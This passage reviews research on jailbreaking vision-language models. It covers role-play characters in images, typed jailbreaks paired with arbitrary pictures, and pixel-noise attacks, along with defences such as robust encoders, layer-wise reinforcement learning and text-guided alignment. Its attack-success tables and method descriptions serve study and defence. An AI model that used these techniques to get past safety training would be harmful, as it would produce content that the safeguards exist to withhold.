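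The researchers selected one all-purpose character using LLaVA-1.6 and another using Qwen-VL-Chat, then tried both on all four open models with new questions.

| Model used to select the character | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen-VL-Chat | OmniLMM-12B | InternVL-1.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 45.0 | 33.0 | 24.5 | 28.3 | 32.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 38.0 | 31.8 | 20.0 | 28.0 | 29.4 |

These averages include the model on which each character was selected. Excluding that model, the averages are 28.6% and 28.7%, so both characters transferred about equally well. Tailored characters had also averaged 28.7% on Qwen-VL-Chat, OmniLMM and InternVL, nearly the same as the single character chosen on LLaVA. An attacker could therefore prepare a character on an open model and reuse it elsewhere with little loss. This test did not include Gemini, so it provides no evidence about transfer to commercial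 models.

### Two defences that left the image pathway unchanged

Ma and colleagues tested their attack against two defences. One was a system prompt telling the model to check both the picture and the text for malicious content and to refuse if it found any. The other was ECSO ("Eyes Closed, Safety On"), in which the model judges whether its own answer is unsafe. If so, it writes a caption for the picture and answers again from the caption, without seeing the picture.

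| Attack (average of four open models) | No defence | System prompt | ECSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench attack | 16.6% | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| FigStep | 19.9% | 10.3% | 17.1% |
| Visual-RolePlay | 30.1% | 24.3% | 25.6% |

When the system prompt reminded the model to look for harmful content, Visual-RolePlay lost about a fifth of its success, FigStep lost half, and the MM-SafetyBench attack lost almost three-quarters. The reminder seems to do less when the model has also been told to play someone who would provide such content.

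ECSO takes the idea behind representation alignment to an extreme by replacing the picture with text, rather than making the picture's vectors more like text. Visual-RolePlay's success rate fell by only about a seventh with ECSO. The caption may have described the character in text, where the role-play could still work, or the model may have failed to recognise that its first answer was unsafe and so never written a caption. The success rates do not distinguish between these two failures, and only the first would be evidence against representation alignment.

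### Typed jailbreaks with any picture attached

Several of the same researchers had already asked whether jailbreaks written for text models would work on vision-language models. In *JailBreakV*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) built JailBreakV-28K, a benchmark of 28,000 attacks, from the RedTeam-2K questions. They tried 89,940 text jailbreak prompts on eight text models and kept the 5,000 that worked on the most models. They then paired each prompt with four types of image (a blank picture, random noise, an ordinary photograph and a generated picture related to the request), which gave 20,000 attacks. The other 8,000 used FigStep and the MM-SafetyBench attacks.

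The researchers ran the benchmark on ten open vision-language models and used Llama Guard to judge the answers.

| Attack | Lowest model | Highest model | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed jailbreak, blank picture | 27.3% | 76.6% | 57.3% |
| Typed jailbreak, random noise | 32.0% | 75.2% | 56.8% |
| Typed jailbreak, ordinary photograph | 26.7% | 73.1% | 54.3% |
| Typed jailbreak, related picture | 30.3% | 76.2% | 57.6% |
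| FigStep | 4.9% | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| MM-SafetyBench, generated picture | 1.3% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| MM-SafetyBench, written phrase | 5.7% | 27.1% | 14.9% |
| MM-SafetyBench, both | 10.0% | 30.0% | 19.5% |

The attached picture hardly changed how often a typed jailbreak succeeded. For nine of the ten models, success rates differed by less than six percentage points between the most and least successful kinds of picture. The exception was Qwen-VL-Chat, which answered 37% of the jailbreaks when they came with an ordinary photograph and 46% when they came with a blank picture. A picture related to the request worked almost no better than one that showed nothing.

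The text models behind these systems gave similar results without any picture. Zephyr-7B, which was not used in selecting the prompts, answered 74.8% of the typed jailbreaks, and OmniLMM-12B, which is built on Zephyr, averaged 75.3% across the four kinds of picture. Other pairs differed more. Vicuna-7B answered 92.7%, while LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is built on it, averaged 61.4%. However, Vicuna-7B was used in selecting the prompts, which probably inflated its rate.

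The findings apply less directly to role-play, because most of the prompts belong to a "template" group that mixes handwritten jailbreaks with text optimised by a program. Role-play prompts have no separate rate, though the handwritten jailbreaks probably include many personas, since users often shared such prompts. In the much smaller group of persuasion prompts, the choice of picture sometimes affected how often a model answered. InstructBLIP-7B answered 33% of them with an ordinary photograph and 54% with an image of random noise.

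Luo and colleagues conclude that typed jailbreaks are more effective than image-based ones. They report an average success rate of 50.5% for typed jailbreaks, although the rates for the ten models average 56.5%. Both figures are well above those for image-based attacks, but the comparison is uneven because the researchers kept only the strongest typed prompts and did not select image-based attacks the same way.

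Success rates for the image-based attacks also vary widely between studies. FigStep succeeded on 84% of requests to LLaVA-1.5-7B in Gong and colleagues' own test and on 8% in this one. The two tests used different questions and different judges. A later evaluation, *REVAL* (2025), found average success above 89% for FigStep and below 50% for MM-SafetyBench. The comparison between kinds of picture is therefore the most reliable result, because the typed prompts, models and judge stayed the same.

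### What a repair could reach

If a typed jailbreak works equally well with a blank picture, changing how the model represents pictures is unlikely to stop it. A blank picture contains nothing harmful for an image encoder to recognise, and the text model would probably comply without any picture. The change could still work if it made every picture push the model towards refusal, but the model would then probably refuse many harmless questions too.

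Repairing the image pathway could help more when the character is in the picture than when it is typed. If the repair made the model treat a pictured character exactly like a typed one, the average attack success rate in Ma and colleagues' results would fall from 33% to 25%. On the RedTeam-2K questions, Qwen-VL-Chat's rate would fall from 29.5% to 2.5%, but InternVL's would fall only from 28.3% to 27.5%. These estimates are rough because a drawing has no exact equivalent in text, but they suggest that the benefit would depend on how well the text model already resists typed characters.

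These studies did not test such a repair, and neither of the defences used against Visual-RolePlay changed the image pathway. Early benchmarks included few defences of any kind. JailBreakV-28K had none, MM-SafetyBench one and FigStep three, according to a comparison in *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025).

Later attacks replaced the single character with whole scenes and other visual contexts, so it became more important to know how much the picture adds. In *MMJailBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the parts of an attack separately. They combined 272 harmful requests with six ways of framing them, including as a story, and five kinds of relevant picture. They tested each combination with the request typed as text and with it written in the picture, which made 16,320 attacks, on 16 models. Average success ranged from 2.2% for GPT-5 to 78.4% for GLM-4.6V, an open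 model. GPT-5 judged all the answers, including its own.

The framing of the request affected compliance most. Relevant pictures also made models more likely to comply, especially pictures that suggested the user had authority, such as an identity credential. Putting the request itself in the picture did not consistently work better than typing it. Like the 2024 studies, Wang and colleagues found that wording matters, but they also found that a picture can weaken refusals without containing the request. Training models only to recognise harmful requests written in pictures would not address that effect.

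## Training the image encoder itself, 2023 to 2025

Researchers first defended the image pathway by retraining the image encoder to resist perturbation attacks, which add noise to an image's pixels. They did not design this training to help the encoder recognise a harmful character or demonstration.

### Jailbreaks made of pixel noise

In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) showed that a single picture could undo much of a model's safety training. They used a program to adjust the pixels of a panda photograph until the model became likely to produce a small set of derogatory sentences. They then gave the model the altered photograph along with typed harmful requests, many on other subjects.

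A limit called ε (epsilon) controls how visible the noise is. Colour values in a picture run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 16/255 means no value may change by more than 16. The main test used MiniGPT-4, built on Vicuna-13B, with 40 requests and ten answers to each. The researchers read the answers themselves. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Picture | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
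|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered panda | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Noise up to 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Noise up to 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| Noise up to 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| No limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |

The derogatory sentences contained no disinformation or instructions for crime, yet the model became more likely to write both. Qi and colleagues compare their method to prompt tuning, in which a program adjusts a model's input until the model performs a task shown in a few examples. The noisy picture is therefore somewhat like an in-context jailbreak, except that the examples are used beforehand to adjust the pixels and never appear in the prompt.

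The same method also worked with text, but optimising a string of 32 text tokens took about 12 times as much computation and was less effective than the unlimited picture in all four categories.

### Noise that works on one model only

An attacker needs a model's weights to make such a picture, because the program has to calculate how each pixel affects the answer. Commercial models would still be at risk if a picture made on an open model also worked on them.

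Qi and colleagues found some evidence of this when they gave models sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. Pictures optimised on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic continuations from 34% to 58% on InstructBLIP, which is also built on Vicuna, but only from 9% to 18% on a LLaVA model built on Llama 2 Chat.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 40 open models with a harder test, which required answers to be both offensive and useful to someone with harmful aims. Every optimised image worked on the model it was made for, but hardly any worked on another model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. An image optimised on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group.

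The attack did transfer between closely related models. The researchers optimised a picture on one model and tried it on three others that had started from the same weights and trained on the same data plus some extra. The picture raised the three models' scores for harmful usefulness, as rated by Claude 3 Opus, from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original model. A picture optimised on a model after one pass through its training data had little effect on the same model after three passes. However, a picture optimised on eight models closely related to a target usually worked almost as well on the target as on those eight.

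Results from Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that noise mainly threatens open models and close copies of them, though they do not rule out transferable images. Role-play characters are not limited in this way, since those used in Visual-RolePlay kept most of their effect when moved between open models.

### Training an encoder to resist noise

The standard defence against noise is adversarial training. A program finds the noise that does the most damage, and the network then trains on pictures containing that noise until its output is correct. Qi and colleagues doubted that this would stop their attack. They thought it would take too much computation for models of this size, and noted that most versions assume a fixed list of possible answers and that an attacker need not keep the noise small.

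Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, avoided the first two problems by training only the encoder. Their method, FARE, needs no labels and no text. For one picture, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z - x\|_{\infty} \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $x$ is the clean picture and $z$ is the same picture with noise. The expression under "max" limits the change in each colour value to at most $\varepsilon$. The encoder in training is $\phi$, and $\phi_{\text{Org}}$ is the original CLIP encoder, left unchanged. The double bars with the 2s give the squared distance between the two encoders' outputs.

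Suppose the original encoder turns a photograph of a bicycle into the vector (3, 4). The worst noise within the limit moves the output to (0, 8), so the loss, which is the squared distance between the two vectors, is 3² + 4² = 25. Training adjusts the encoder until the noisy photograph gives, say, (3, 5), which reduces the loss to 1. The method repeats this for every picture in the training set.

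Schlarmann and colleagues trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, with limits of 2/255 and 4/255. This took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. They then put the new encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B without retraining the projector or the language model.

One test used noise of up to 4/255 to try to make LLaVA produce an exact sentence of the attacker's choice, such as false financial advice. The attack succeeded in all 150 attempts with the original encoder and in none with the encoder trained at 4/255.

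### The same requests without noise

For the jailbreak test, Schlarmann and colleagues repeated the attack by Qi and colleagues, using the same 40 harmful requests. They optimised new noise against each encoder, including TeCoA, an earlier kind trained on labelled pictures. The table shows how many of the 40 requests succeeded.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | No noise | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
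| Original CLIP | 12 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| TeCoA | 14 | 14 | 14 | 23 |
| FARE | 13 | 15 | 16 | 23 |

With moderate noise, the retrained encoders reduced the number of harmful answers to roughly the level without noise, but no lower. With clean images, LLaVA answered 12 requests with the original encoder and 13 with FARE, a difference too small to be meaningful. The researchers call the jailbreak test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness.

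The loss explains why the first column hardly changes. The permitted versions of $z$ include the clean picture $x$, so the loss can reach zero only if the new encoder gives the clean picture exactly the same vectors as the original encoder did. FARE's developers wanted this so that the encoder could fit into an existing model without harming ordinary use.

Suppose that $x$ is the drawing of the gossipy neighbour, with her caption and a question about how a novel ends. The drawing contains no noise to remove. A perfect FARE encoder would send the language model the same vectors as the encoder did before training, and the language model would give the same answer. The same is true of a picture that shows an assistant giving away the endings of five other novels. The training preserves whatever a clean picture conveys, including a character or a demonstration. It also cannot affect a character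 described in typed text, because the text bypasses the encoder.

This argument is based on the training loss rather than an experiment. Schlarmann and colleagues did not include role-play or in-context attacks in their jailbreak test, and they paired the clean images with plain typed requests.

Real encoders also fall short of the perfect case. LLaVA's score on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, fell from 37.1 to 27.6 with a FARE encoder trained at 4/255. An encoder that reads less well might stop some harmful requests written in pictures, but only by making the model worse at reading harmless text too.

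### Sim-CLIP+ on noise and on readable pictures

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*, tested a similar encoder on a wider set of jailbreaks. Their method, Sim-CLIP+, passes a clean picture and a noisy copy through the same encoder and trains it to make the two outputs point in the same direction:

$$L = -\cos(R_p, R_c)$$

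$R_c$ is the vector for the clean picture and $R_p$ the vector for the noisy ("perturbed") one. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the two vectors point the same way. An encoder could also reach −1 by giving every picture the same vector, which would make it useless. To prevent this, each training step holds one vector fixed while moving the other towards it, then swaps their roles and averages the two losses.

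Unlike FARE, Sim-CLIP+ does not compare its output with the original encoder's, so its vectors for clean pictures may drift. The loss does not push them towards refusal, because the training does not label pictures as harmful or harmless.

The researchers put the encoder into two LLaVA models, one built on Llama 2 13B Chat and one on Vicuna-7B. Two of their three attacks, VisualAdv and ImgJP, use only noise. VisualAdv comes from Qi and colleagues, and ImgJP optimises a picture so that the model begins its answer by agreeing. HADES combines harmful words written in the picture, a generated harmful image and noise. The table also includes JailGuard, a defence that leaves the encoder unchanged and compares the answers the model gives to altered copies of the input.

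| Attack | Language model | Original CLIP | FARE | Sim-CLIP+ | JailGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualAdv, 16/255 | Llama 2 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 14.1 | 15.0 |
| VisualAdv, 16/255 | Vicuna | 30.3 | 26.4 | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| VisualAdv, 128/255 | Llama 2 | 30.4 | 15.2 | 14.2 | 16.4 |
| VisualAdv, 128/255 | Vicuna | 37.0 | 25.1 | 23.4 | 28.7 |
| ImgJP, 16/255 | Llama 2 | 28.0 | 18.3 | 15.0 | 21.0 |
| ImgJP, 16/255 | Vicuna | 34.0 | 24.0 | 19.3 | 26.0 |
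| HADES, violence | Llama 2 | 84.0 | 74.5 | 64.1 | 65.0 |
| HADES, violence | Vicuna | 96.0 | 77.0 | 72.3 | 71.3 |
| HADES, toxic requests | Llama 2 | 82.0 | 76.3 | 73.3 | 61.0 |
| HADES, toxic requests | Vicuna | 92.0 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 73.1 |

The VisualAdv rows give the average percentage of toxic answers across several measures, and the other rows give attack success rates. Sim-CLIP+ cut these figures by 28% to 53% for the noise attacks, but by only 11% to 25% for HADES. Between 64% and 74% of HADES attacks still succeeded.

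HADES is the only one of the three attacks with readable content, but it also contains noise, and the test does not separate the two. Removing the noise might account for the whole reduction. Testing HADES without noise would have shown whether Sim-CLIP+ does anything against readable harmful words and images.

The noise results have weaknesses too. Hossain and Imteaj made the ImgJP pictures on MiniGPT-4 and tested them on LLaVA, so they didn't adapt the attack to the defended model. Since Schaeffer and colleagues found little transfer between models, some of the successful attacks may have used requests that LLaVA would have answered with any picture. Hossain and Imteaj report no success rate for ordinary pictures, and they tested only 25 requests. In the VisualAdv results, 43% of one model's answers had at least one toxic attribute while 48% had the attribute "toxicity", which is impossible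 if both figures describe the same answers.

The study did not test role-play or in-context attacks. A direct test would run the same LLaVA model on the Visual-RolePlay pictures, without noise, once with its original encoder and once with a retrained one. It would also have to measure how well each version reads harmless text, to rule out that the retrained model failed to read the question.

Hossain and Imteaj found almost no loss of ordinary ability. The Llama 2 model's caption score was 121.9 with the original encoder and 122.3 with Sim-CLIP+. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, found a much larger loss with Sim-CLIP, the encoder from which Sim-CLIP+ was developed. It lowered LLaVA's caption score on the same collection of photographs from 126.5 to 106.8, and its TextVQA score from 44.1 to 24.9.

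### Larger encoders, trained against noise from the start

Malik and colleagues argue that FARE and Sim-CLIP train too briefly to gain much resistance. They took encoders that other researchers had trained against noise on web datasets of about a billion images, then trained LLaVA with these encoders so that the language model could adapt to them.

Under noise of up to 4/255, LLaVA's caption score was 3.6 with the original encoder, 35.1 with FARE and 76.6 with the largest new encoder. Without noise, the largest new encoder scored 110.4 on captions but only 24.3 on TextVQA, so it reads text about as poorly as Sim-CLIP.

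The paper also reports an improvement of more than 10% against jailbreaks. Its overview of jailbreaks includes harmful text written in pictures, but not role-play characters or in-context demonstrations. Because the language model trains alongside the new encoder, a gain on pictures containing text could come from either the encoder or the language model.

*SCAM* (2025) gives a reason to test complete models instead of encoders alone. It studies typographic attacks, in which a misleading word in a scene makes a model misidentify what it sees. Some encoders resist these attacks better than LLaVA's, but when the researchers trained a LLaVA model with one of them, the benefit did not carry over to the complete model. The experiment was small, with one language model, two encoders and no tuning of the training settings, and the more resistant encoder had not been trained against noise. *SCAM*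 also cites Malik and colleagues as evidence that noise-resistant encoders can reduce errors caused by typographic attacks.

Work on noise has continued. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) measures how accurately LLaVA-1.5-7B with robust encoders writes captions and answers questions under pixel noise. These scores don't measure whether the model refuses harmful requests.

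### Taking the picture from an earlier layer

Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Alignment*, found a weakness in the image pathway that requires neither noise nor a harmful picture. LLaVA-1.5's encoder has 24 layers, which all produce vectors of the same size. The model normally sends the second-to-last layer's output to the projector. The researchers stopped the encoder at an earlier layer and sent that layer's output instead. Developers sometimes use this technique, known as early exit, to save computation.

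Researchers paired harmless pictures with undisguised harmful requests and tried every layer of the image encoder as the exit, the layer whose output goes to the language model. Refusals varied with the exit layer in LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision. For example, LLaVA-NeXT normally refused a typed request for weapon instructions paired with a picture of cars, but it complied when the exit was layer 10 or 11.

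For LLaVA-1.5, they report average attack success rates for three groups of layers. Layers 17 to 24, which include the normal exit, had the lowest rate on each of three test sets. On harmful requests from AdvBench paired with everyday photographs, the rate was 51% for that group and 83% for layers 1 to 8.

Bachu and colleagues give two explanations for this. The one that fits the experiment better is that the language model was trained on vectors from only one of the encoder's layers, so vectors from another layer, combined with a harmful request, produce an input that safety training did not cover. This resembles the "mismatched generalisation" that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described for encoded text. The other explanation is that harmful information is distributed unevenly across the encoder's layers. It fits less well because the pictures were harmless and the harmful request was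 in the text, which did not change.

The early-layer figures may overstate the harm. Bachu and colleagues say that early exits sometimes produced incomplete or incoherent answers, and that Llama Guard, the judge, counted an answer as harmful even if it only claimed to be able to make a weapon. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures was 25% with layers 1 to 8 and 74% with layers 17 to 24. But a typed harmful request needs no information from the picture, so the model could often still answer it.

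A user of a hosted model cannot choose the exit layer, and the researchers do not present early exit as a new jailbreak. They are more concerned about models that use several layers, as Qwen3-VL does. These models are trained with those layers in use, so they may not have the same weakness, but safety training would have to cover the combination of layers.

### Reinforcement learning for each layer

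The proposed remedy is layer-wise proximal policy optimisation, or L-PPO. Bachu and colleagues adapted a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes an answer, a separate reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. They trained the reward model on 160,000 prompts with human preferences between answers. L-PPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(-K\hat{A},\; -\mathrm{clip}(K,\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,\hat{A}\big)\Big], \qquad K = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid P(e_l),\, e_T)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid P(e_l),\, e_T)}$$

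Here, $y$ is the answer and $e_T$ stands for the vectors of the typed request. The projector $P$ maps $e_l$, the encoder's output at layer $l$, into the language model's input space. $K$ compares the answer's probability under the updated model, $\pi_{\text{new}}$, with its probability before the update. $\hat{A}$ is positive if the answer scored better than expected and negative if it scored worse, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over requests and answers.

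For a refusal that scores well, raising its probability lowers the loss. The "clip" term removes any further benefit once $K$ reaches $1+\delta$, so if $\delta$ were 0.2, raising the refusal's probability by more than 20% in an update would not lower the loss further. The score also includes a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. Ordinary training of this kind uses the encoder's normal exit, and L-PPO differs only in using layer $l$.

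L-PPO takes its name from the encoder's layers, but it trains small additions to the language model's weights and keeps both the encoder and the projector frozen. It therefore teaches the language model to refuse when it receives unfamiliar image vectors.

They tested it on LLaVA-1.5 after training on questions from RedTeam-2K. The table gives average attack success rates in per cent before and after training.

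| Test set | Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–16 | Layers 17–24 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedTeam-2K questions kept out of training | 53.8 → 18.4 | 49.3 → 9.6 | 48.6 → 3.5 | 50.6 → 10.5 |
| Ten AdvBench requests, each with ten pictures | 75.4 → 45.2 | 70.0 → 47.5 | 48.5 → 21.3 | 64.6 → 38.0 |
| AdvBench requests with everyday photographs | 83.3 → 67.9 | 53.5 → 37.8 | 51.2 → 21.6 | 62.7 → 42.4 |

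The improvement was greatest on questions from the collection used in training. On AdvBench requests, about two in five attacks still succeeded. Three volunteers who judged answers without knowing which model had produced them also found a clear reduction. Average accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures fell only from 48.7% to 48.2%.

Some of the new answers were not proper refusals. In two published examples with layers 9 and 13, the trained model apologised and said it was not sure what the user was asking. Such an answer is harmless, but it does not show that the model recognised the request as harmful. L-PPO also works on one layer at a time, and the researchers left a version for all layers to future work.

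The tests paired plain harmful requests with harmless pictures and did not include role-play or in-context demonstrations. L-PPO changes the language model, so it could affect how the model responds to typed role-play in a way that retraining the encoder cannot. But it rewards refusals of requests made in the user's own voice, and role-play has often jailbroken text models with that kind of training.

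## Matching images to text inside the model, 2024

Xu and colleagues tried to bring pictures closer to text by training a model to give a picture hidden states similar to those of a written description. Noise-resistant encoders and L-PPO do not bring the two closer. Unlike the encoder studies, the study by Xu and colleagues includes tests labelled as role-play and in-context attacks.

### The same content as text and as a picture

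The researchers first measured how much less safe the models were when given content as pictures instead of text. They collected 20,531 pictures from two public datasets. One supplied 10,631 pictures of alcohol, cigarettes, guns, knives and insulting gestures, and the other supplied 9,900 gory or pornographic ones. They used LLaVA-NeXT to caption each picture, so they had the same content in both forms, and then asked each model to describe it.

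The table gives defence success rates in per cent.

| Content | LLaVA-1.6, text | LLaVA-1.6, picture | InstructBLIP, text | InstructBLIP, picture | Qwen-VL-Chat, text | Qwen-VL-Chat, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 26.78 | 1.05 | 15.46 | 1.28 | 70.64 | 4.23 |
| Gore | 11.72 | 0.56 | 7.11 | 0.12 | 33.86 | 1.46 |
| Insulting gestures | 42.97 | 0.78 | 30.22 | 0.57 | 76.26 | 5.15 |
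| Alcohol | 32.03 | 0.25 | 21.05 | 0.00 | 83.25 | 5.48 |
| Cigarettes | 22.84 | 0.17 | 15.76 | 0.00 | 82.80 | 4.41 |
| Guns | 51.94 | 1.95 | 39.27 | 0.75 | 86.90 | 5.72 |
| Knives | 43.06 | 1.22 | 30.60 | 0.23 | 88.73 | 5.40 |

LLaVA-1.6, built on the text model Mistral-7B, defended against 51.94% of the captions about guns but only 1.95% of the pictures. Qwen-VL-Chat was much safer on text, but its defense rate on pictures was always below 6%.

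The test has two limits. A caption names the gun, but the model has to recognise it in a picture, so the two forms are not equally easy to judge. The request is also mild. In one published example, the picture shows a man sipping a beer and the user asks for a description of the scene. A model that describes him fails the test, though few people would call the answer harmful.

Newer models still treat harmful text and harmful images differently. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) describes refusals learned on text as often failing when the harmful content is visual. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models, including versions of Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, and found that refusal depended mainly on the typed question. Five of the ten refused more than 90% of directly harmful questions whatever picture came with them. When the typed question was a neutral template,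 refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% for harmful photographs and from 61% to 100% for harmful text written in a picture. Models seem to apply their text refusals fairly well to words in a picture, but less reliably to what a photograph shows.

### Finding the layers where refusal begins

To explain the gap, Xu and colleagues looked for the layers where a model starts to refuse harmful text. They computed word probabilities from every layer, not just the final one, and measured how much each word's probability changed from one layer to the next:

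$$P_j(x \mid t, s) = \mathrm{softmax}(W H_j), \qquad D_j(x \mid t, s) = \log \frac{P_j(x \mid t, s)}{P_{j-1}(x \mid t, s)}$$

Here $t$ is the harmful text, $s$ is the instruction, and $H_j$ is the last token's hidden state at layer $j$. The matrix $W$ turns that hidden state into a score for every word $x$ in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. $D_j$ is positive for a word that has become more likely.

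Suppose the probability of "sorry" rises from 0.1% at layer 14 to 2% at layer 15, while that of "the" rises from 10% to 12%. The change for "sorry" is log 20, or about 3.0, and the change for "the" is log 1.2, or about 0.2. "The" is still more likely, but "sorry" has grown by a larger factor. The procedure goes through the layers in order and stops at the first one where an apologetic word has grown by a larger factor than any other word. If there is no such layer, it records that refusal never began.

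The researchers had instructed the model to answer "Sorry but I cannot..." if the input was harmful. The procedure may therefore find where the model starts to follow that instruction, which may not be where it starts to refuse without being told to.

To see what the model was using in those layers, the researchers then had GPT-4o identify the harmful words in each caption and measured how much of the last token's attention went to them. This attention peaked in the same layers where apologetic words began to increase.

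A masking test gave stronger evidence because it changed the model's processing instead of only observing it. The researchers blocked attention to the harmful words in five layers at a time. Defence rates on text fell most when they blocked it in the layers the procedure had identified, so information about the harmful words seems to reach the refusal in those layers.

### Comparing pictures with captions, layer by layer

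For each picture and its caption, the researchers separately averaged the hidden states of the image tokens and the text tokens, then computed the cosine between the two averages. In the refusal layers, this cosine was well below the one a large version of CLIP gave for the same pairs. They concluded that the picture's meaning had shifted away from the caption's, so the refusal layers could not detect the harm.

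CLIP is a demanding standard for comparison because it was built to match pictures with captions. Cosine similarities from two different models also aren't on the same scale. The comparison shows that pictures and captions are represented differently inside the language model, but not how similar they would have to be for refusals to work.

The last test forced the two closer together. At a chosen layer $j$, the researchers added the caption's average hidden state to the hidden state of every image token:

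$$\mathbf{I}_j^k \leftarrow \mathbf{I}_j^k + \mathrm{mean}(\mathbb{T}_j)$$

$\mathbf{I}_j^k$ is the hidden state of image token $k$, and $\mathbb{T}_j$ is the set of hidden states for the caption. Matching the image states to the caption states markedly raised defence rates on images, with the largest gains from matching in the refusal layers.

This shows that the refusal layers can respond to information in the image tokens. It does not explain why they normally fail to, because the addition also gives the model the contents of a harmful caption. If the model had not recognised the gun in the picture, the caption would supply that information. If it had recognised the gun but not refused, which some later researchers think is the real problem, the caption could still strengthen the signal enough to trigger a refusal.

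### Text-guided alignment

The proposed repair, text-guided alignment (TGA), trains the model to match images to text internally. The researchers started from Mistral-7B and a CLIP encoder and used LLaVA's two training sets. They gave each image two extra texts, a caption written by LLaVA-1.5-13B and the closest match that BEIT-3, a search model, retrieved from a collection of about 1.16 million texts. Nearly all of these were captions with little harmful content, but 5,000 were harmful texts written by Vicuna-13B.

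For the photograph of a bicycle with a flat tyre, the caption might describe exactly that, while the retrieved text might mention a bicycle leaning on a fence. Each training step has two parts. The model first processes the caption alone, which gives the target hidden states. It then processes the retrieved text, the picture and a question about the picture, in that order, so the image tokens can draw on the retrieved text. Training reduces the loss

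$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \Big( -\cos(\bar{\mathbb{I}}_j, \bar{\mathbb{C}}_j) + \log\big[1 + e^{-(\cos(\bar{\mathbb{I}}_j, \bar{\mathbb{C}}_j) - \cos(\bar{\mathbb{R}}_j, \bar{\mathbb{C}}_j))}\big] \Big)$$

$\bar{\mathbb{I}}_j$, $\bar{\mathbb{C}}_j$ and $\bar{\mathbb{R}}_j$ are the average hidden states of the picture, the caption and the retrieved text at layer $j$, and $N$ is the number of layers. The first term pushes the picture's hidden states toward the caption's. The second pushes them to be more similar to the caption's than the retrieved text's hidden states are, which discourages the model from copying the retrieved text into the picture's hidden states.

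Suppose that at one layer the picture's cosine similarity with the caption is 0.6 and the retrieved text's is 0.7. That layer contributes −0.6 + log(1 + e^0.1), about 0.14, to the loss. If training raises the picture's similarity to 0.8 while the retrieved text's stays at 0.7, the contribution falls to −0.8 + log(1 + e^−0.1), about −0.16. The full loss also includes the usual penalty for answering the question badly.

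The researchers first trained only the projector, then all the model's parameters, with one pass through each dataset on 64 V100 graphics processors. To use TGA, a developer would therefore have to repeat a model's visual training, and also caption every picture and retrieve a text for it. The second stage changes both the language model and the image pathway, so a gain in safety could come from either.

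TGA's training includes no examples of a model refusing a picture, so the researchers present it as transferring refusals from text. But the trained model can also receive retrieved text with each new picture, and that text may be harmful if the picture is. In tests, TGA was safer than LLaVA-1.5 without retrieved text, and safer still with it. Giving LLaVA-1.5 the retrieved text did not make it significantly safer. The training therefore matters, but some of TGA's success may come from reading a harmful description as ordinary text.

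### How much of the text model's caution came back

The next table compares the defence success rates, in per cent, of TGA, LLaVA-1.6 and Unlearn-FigS. Unlearn-FigS, from *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024), was trained to avoid harmful answers using FigStep's pictures. All three models use Mistral-7B, and the first column shows that text model's results on the captions.

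| Content | Mistral-7B, text | LLaVA-1.6, picture | Unlearn-FigS, picture | TGA, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 27.45 | 1.05 | 8.76 | 20.65 |
| Gore | 12.31 | 0.56 | 4.27 | 9.48 |
| Insulting gestures | 43.18 | 0.78 | 16.98 | 22.73 |
| Alcohol | 32.52 | 0.25 | 14.31 | 17.92 |
| Cigarettes | 22.57 | 0.17 | 10.10 | 17.29 |
| Guns | 52.46 | 1.95 | 21.42 | 30.83 |
| Knives | 45.91 | 1.22 | 18.55 | 29.42 |
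| Simple average | 33.77 | 0.85 | 13.48 | 21.19 |

TGA recovered between 53% and 77% of Mistral's defence rate, depending on the kind of content. It did much better than LLaVA-1.6, but nearly four in five pictures still got a harmful answer. Mistral itself defended against only about 34% of the captions, so even a perfect transfer would not have exceeded that rate. Qwen-7B-Chat defended against 76% of the same captions, so it had a much higher defence rate to transfer, but Xu and colleagues trained TGA only on Mistral.

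Stronger refusals in the text model do not automatically transfer to images. When the researchers built a vision-language model in the usual way on a text model with extra safety training, its average defence rate on images was about 8%.

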